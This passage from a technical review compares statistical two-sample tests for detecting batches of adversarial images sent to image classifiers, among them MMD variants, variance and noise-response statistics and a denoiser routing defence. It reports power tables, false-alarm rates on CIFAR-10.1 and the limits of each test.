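Tuning matters more once the representation is good enough for the attack to leave a detectable difference. On Kaleche's text embeddings, a smaller bandwidth raised the AUC from 60% to 100%. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with PGD at 4/255, MMD-DUAL, which combines several kernels, had 97.8% power with sets of 20, compared with 48.6% for SAMMD. The choice of kernel can therefore double the power, although Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD's weakness lies in what it measures and not just in the kernel.

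## Small, mixed and shifted test sets

Most of the power figures for SAMMD, the MMD test that combines pixels with penultimate-layer activations, come from sets of 500 images, all of them adversarial. A monitor may have only ten or twenty queries to test, most queries in a batch may be clean, and an entirely clean batch may still differ from the reference set. Zhou and colleagues tested all three conditions.

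### Small sets

The figures below are power in per cent at a 5% false-alarm rate. The attack is PGD with ε = 4/255 on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and every input in the test sets is adversarial.

| Test | 10 inputs | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2 | 48.6 | 65.0 | 75.6 | 83.2 |
| MMDAgg | 34.2 | 47.6 | 63.2 | 81.6 | 91.2 |
| MMD-FUSE | 52.4 | 89.2 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 |
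| MMD-DUAL | 75.2 | 97.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

SAMMD misses about 70% of adversarial sets when each has ten inputs. The other three tests compute MMD with several kernels, so the defender does not have to rely on one bandwidth. MMDAgg tests each kernel separately and corrects for the number of tests. MMD-FUSE combines the MMD values into a smooth version of their maximum. MMD-DUAL weights the values by how they vary together, so that two kernels carrying the same information do not count twice. Zhou and colleagues gave each of these tests only two kernels, to match the two statistics in their own method, and more kernels might have changed the results.

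Some of these figures differ between the paper's tables. For sets of 50 under the same attack, SAMMD has a power of 83.2% here but 56.2% in a table on transferred attacks. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE have 91.2% and 100% here, but 100% and 90.8% in the table on mixed sets, as if the two rows had been swapped. Small gaps between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

### Partly adversarial sets

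If a share η of the test inputs is adversarial and the rest are clean, the MMD between the reference distribution and this mixture is η times the MMD for a fully adversarial set, so squared MMD scales with η². Squared MMD falls to 36% of its fully adversarial value when 40% of the inputs are clean, and to 4% when 80% are clean.

Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images into sets of 50. These are the percentages of sets that each test flagged:

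| Test | 0% clean | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 82.8 | 62.0 | 34.4 | 19.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| MMDAgg | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 54.8 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| MMD-FUSE | 90.8 | 68.2 | 33.0 | 16.8 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| MMD-DUAL | 100 | 99.0 | 80.6 | 27.4 | 6.8 | 4.0 |

When a test set is 80% clean, it still contains ten adversarial images, but SAMMD flags it no more often than chance. As the share of clean images grows, the multi-kernel tests perform better than SAMMD at first but eventually fail too.

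### Spread and the mean embedding

Better kernels cannot fully solve this problem if, as Zhou and colleagues argue, attacks mainly change the spread of the activations and not their mean embedding. In their plots of individual batches, the adversarial ones had clearly higher spread than the clean ones, but the two groups' MMD values largely overlapped.

With a characteristic kernel, distributions that differ in spread must also have different mean embeddings. This contradicts the argument taken literally, but the two are compatible because the difference between the embeddings can be small compared with the noise in its estimate.

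The spread of a distribution P is

V_P = E k(X, X) − E k(X, X′)

where X and X′ are independent activations. With a Gaussian kernel the first term is 1, so the spread is one minus the average similarity between two activations. The variance discrepancy (VD) is the squared difference in spread:

VD(P, Q) = (V_P − V_Q)²

The average similarity E k(X, X′) is also the squared length of the mean embedding μ_P. VD therefore compares the lengths of two mean embeddings, whereas MMD measures the distance between them. Two vectors of different lengths cannot coincide, and with a Gaussian kernel

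|V_P − V_Q| ≤ 2 · MMD(P, Q)

so any difference in spread also produces a non-zero MMD. The reverse is false. The sets {0, 1} and {3, 4} from the earlier example have the same spread, so their VD is zero, although they do not overlap.

VD thus uses less information than MMD, but it can have more power in small sets because it also picks up less noise. Suppose that clean activations follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 64 dimensions, and that an attack raises the variance of every coordinate by 10% without moving the centre. Both sets contain 50 activations, and the bandwidth is the typical distance between two clean activations, about 11.3. A calculation with the unbiased estimators gives:

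| Quantity | True difference | Standard deviation for clean sets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.029 | 0.011 | 2.7 |
| Squared MMD | 0.00037 | 0.0021 | 0.17 |

A test of the spread would catch most of these sets, while MMD would flag them barely more often than clean ones. The ratio for squared MMD grows in proportion to set size, so it would reach 2.7 at about 800 activations per set. The guarantee for characteristic kernels still holds, but here it helps only if the defender can collect hundreds of queries.

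### The response to random noise

The second statistic of Zhou and colleagues uses noise to look for instability around each input. For an image x, the defender draws K noise patterns δ₁, …, δ_K, adds each to the image and records the activation φ(x + δ_k). The covariance matrix of these activations is

C_x = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_k (φ(x + δ_k) − φ̄_x)(φ(x + δ_k) − φ̄_x)ᵀ

where φ̄_x is their average. The matrix has large entries in directions where a little noise moves the activation a long way. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) compares these matrices between the reference and test sets:

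PCD(P, Q) = E ρ(C_X, C_X′) + E ρ(C_Y, C_Y′) − 2E ρ(C_X, C_Y)

Here ρ is a kernel that measures the similarity of two matrices, so PCD is a squared MMD that represents each input by its response to noise instead of its activation.

The experiments used 200 noise patterns per image with a standard deviation of 1/255, and reduced the dimension of the activations first. The extra passes through the network make PCD slow. One test on CIFAR-10 took 0.117 seconds, compared with 0.016 for VD and 0.024 for SAMMD. With sets of ten, the power stayed at about 50% with 100 patterns but fell to 35% with 50.

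In an artificial two-dimensional problem, VD and PCD responded to different changes in the test data. Widening the test distribution raised VD from 0.004 to 0.218 and left PCD at zero. Moving the test points towards the decision boundary raised PCD from zero to 1.64 and left VD at about 0.003.

USAD combines the two. If T is the pair (VD, PCD) and S is the covariance matrix of that pair across clean batches, the combined statistic is

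TᵀS⁻¹T

This puts VD and PCD on a common scale and avoids counting shared information twice. A permutation test then sets the threshold.

### What the new statistics detect

Against PGD at 4/255 on the ResNet-18, VD and USAD had 100% power at every set size from 10 to 50. PCD had 48.6% with ten inputs, 82.8% with twenty and 100% with fifty. In the mixed sets of 50, the percentages flagged were:

| Test | 0% clean | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
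|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 77.8 | 6.0 |
| PCD | 99.6 | 95.2 | 35.6 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| USAD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 35.0 | 3.8 |

When 80% of a test set is clean, VD alone detects more than twice as many sets as USAD, because USAD also includes PCD, which adds noise and almost no signal. Adding MMD as a third statistic similarly reduced USAD's power, from 76.9% to 61.1% in a separate experiment with ε = 1/255.

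Mixing affects VD in a less simple way than MMD. If A is the distribution of adversarial activations, the spread of the mixture is

(1 − η)V_P + ηV_A + η(1 − η)MMD²(P, A)

The last term appears because the spread of two separated groups combined is larger than the weighted average of their individual spreads. This term adds to the signal when adversarial activations are more spread out than clean ones, but can cancel it when they are less spread out. For example, if the clean spread is 0.40, the adversarial spread is 0.35 and the squared MMD is 0.10, a half-and-half mixture has a spread of exactly 0.40. This matches the clean spread, so VD cannot detect the mixture at any set size.

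VD's perfect scores also depend on the network. These are the powers, in per cent, for sets of 50 at ε = 4/255 in two other settings, a wider network called WideResNet-28 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K:

| Setting | SAMMD | VD | PCD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10, PGD | 36.7 | 32.1 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K, FGSM | 40.2 | 51.6 | 93.1 | 96.6 |

On the WideResNet, VD was slightly worse than SAMMD, and nearly all the power came from the response to noise. A change in spread therefore describes PGD well on one network, but it is not a general property of adversarial activations. This is the main argument for using USAD rather than VD alone, since a defender rarely knows in advance which change an attack will cause.

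The earlier finding that SAMMD still works when the attacker uses a different network holds less well for small sets. With activations from ResNet-18 and sets of 50, SAMMD detected 99.5% of sets when AutoAttack had targeted ResNet-18, but 38.7% when the attack had targeted WideResNet-28. USAD detected every set in both cases.

Against attackers who know the statistic, power falls, and larger sets restore part of it.

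### A few adversarial inputs among many

A larger test set should compensate for a smaller adversarial share, but only up to a point. Zhou and colleagues express the trade-off through an effective sample size

N = nm/(n + m)

for n reference inputs and m test inputs. They show that the probability of missing an attack depends on N · η² · Δ², where Δ measures how strongly the attack changes the statistic. If Δ stays about the same, halving the adversarial share requires four times the effective sample size.

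Enlarging the test set alone cannot provide this. With 100 reference inputs, N is 33 for a test set of 50 and 91 for a test set of 1,000, and it never reaches 100. The effect is visible in an experiment with PGD at ε = 8/255 and a fixed reference set of 100, which gave these percentages of flagged sets:

| Adversarial share | Test | 50 inputs | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | USAD | 65.0 | 88.9 | 96.1 |
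| 10% | MMD-DUAL | 18.9 | 37.8 | 57.8 |
| 5% | USAD | 15.0 | 31.9 | 39.6 |
| 5% | MMD-DUAL | 5.6 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| 2% | USAD | 5.0 | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| 2% | MMD-DUAL | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

By the rule of four, a test at a 5% share would need an effective sample size of 133 to match USAD's result with 50 inputs at 10%. This requires more than 133 reference inputs. Collecting reference images is usually easier than waiting for more queries, so a defender who expects diluted attacks should enlarge the reference set first.

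SAMMD, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE had detection rates between 3% and 8% even when 10% of the test set was adversarial, whatever the size of the set. Zhou and colleagues state that each figure comes from 500 tests, but every rate for SAMMD and MMD-DUAL is a multiple of 1/90, which suggests only 90 tests. The lower rates in the table are therefore uncertain by several percentage points. When 1% of the test set was adversarial, no method's detection rate was much higher than its false-alarm rate.

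When a test flags a mixed batch, the defender can split VD and PCD into a contribution from each input and inspect the inputs with the largest contributions first. This can help find, for example, four adversarial images among twenty, but the ranking has no guaranteed error rate.

### Clean sets that trigger the test

A rejection still means only that the distributions differ, which may not be due to an attack. With VD and PCD, a harmless change in spread or in the response to noise can cause a rejection.

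Zhou and colleagues measured false alarms using CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs meant to match CIFAR-10. They compared batches of 50 unmanipulated images from it with reference sets of 100 CIFAR-10 images. VD flagged 9.75% of the batches and PCD 7.77%, instead of the intended 5%. The permutation test had not failed, because the two collections do differ slightly. Larger batches would make the test more sensitive to both attacks and this difference, so unwanted alarms should become more common.

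The same statistics flagged every batch of PGD images at 4/255, and these batches scored much higher than the CIFAR-10.1 batches. The AUC for separating the two was 99.96% for PCD and 100% for VD. At thresholds that flagged only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, PCD detected 99.57% of the PGD batches and VD detected 99.93%.

This separation depends only on the size of the score, and it works here because the harmless shift is mild and the attack is not mixed with clean queries. A weaker attack, or one hidden among clean queries, would score lower, and images from a new camera might score higher than CIFAR-10.1 did. An unusual mix of classes could also raise the score, because the activations of fifty dog photographs are probably much less scattered than those of fifty assorted images, and VD reacts to a decrease in spread as well as an increase. Part of the change in spread under attack may likewise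 come from a change in the mix of predicted classes.

Zhou and colleagues suggest distribution closeness testing, which replaces the null hypothesis of equal distributions with one that allows a small difference. The defender would choose the tolerance using examples of acceptable change, just as the 1% threshold was chosen using CIFAR-10.1. Zhou and colleagues leave a formal procedure with guarantees for future work, and the defender would still have to anticipate which changes are acceptable.

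### Sending suspicious batches to a denoiser

A false alarm does less harm if the system can still answer the flagged queries. DDAD, a method from Zhang and colleagues, uses MMD to decide which of two routes a batch takes. The error bound discussed earlier motivated this design. *One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang et al., 2025), the published version, shortens the method's name to DAD.

To prepare, the researchers first tune an MMD kernel of the same form as SAMMD's on clean and adversarial images. They then train a denoiser, a network that takes in an altered image and outputs a cleaned one. They train it on adversarial examples with random noise added, aiming both to keep the MMD between its outputs and clean images small and to have its outputs classified correctly.

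In use, the system compares each batch of 100 images with clean images held back for this purpose. If the MMD is below a threshold, the whole batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, it passes through the denoiser first.

The preprint reports accuracy under attacks that account for the entire defence. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a WideResNet-28 with DDAD correctly classified 94.16% of clean images and 67.53% of attacked ones. The most robust alternative for that network, a classifier trained on adversarial examples, reached 87.51% and 63.38%. On ImageNet-1K with ε = 4/255, DDAD reached 78.61% and 53.85%, compared with 70.74% and 42.15% for the most robust alternative, which uses a generative model to clean every image.

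Routing itself improves only the clean accuracy. When every image went through the denoiser, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.07% on clean images and 71.76% on attacked ones. MMD thus adds nine points on clean images and costs about four under attack. For mixed batches, one can compare the reported accuracy with what the denoiser alone would achieve if its two accuracies simply averaged out:

| Adversarial share | DDAD | Denoiser alone, estimated |
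|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| 10% | 91.2 | 83.7 |
| 20% | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| 30% | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| 50% | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| 100% | 67.5 | 71.8 |

Routing is worthwhile when attacks are uncommon, and its advantage has nearly gone by the time 30% of the images are adversarial.

Accuracy under attack can be very sensitive to the threshold, which Zhang and colleagues chose from results on validation images (0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet-1K). On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the main attack varied by only about two points across thresholds from 0.05 to 1.00. But on ImageNet-1K, raising the threshold from 0.025 to 0.03 reduced accuracy under attack from 53.75% to 0.46%, presumably because the attacked batches then passed as clean and skipped the denoiser.

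Small batches are also still a problem, because clean accuracy became stable only at about 100 images per batch. Zhang and colleagues propose queueing images, as the monitor described earlier does, which is practical for a busy service but slow for a quiet one. Queueing also means that one user's adversarial images can affect other users' results. If a batch contains enough adversarial images to exceed the threshold, its clean images go through the denoiser too, and the classifier's accuracy on them drops from about 94% to 85%.
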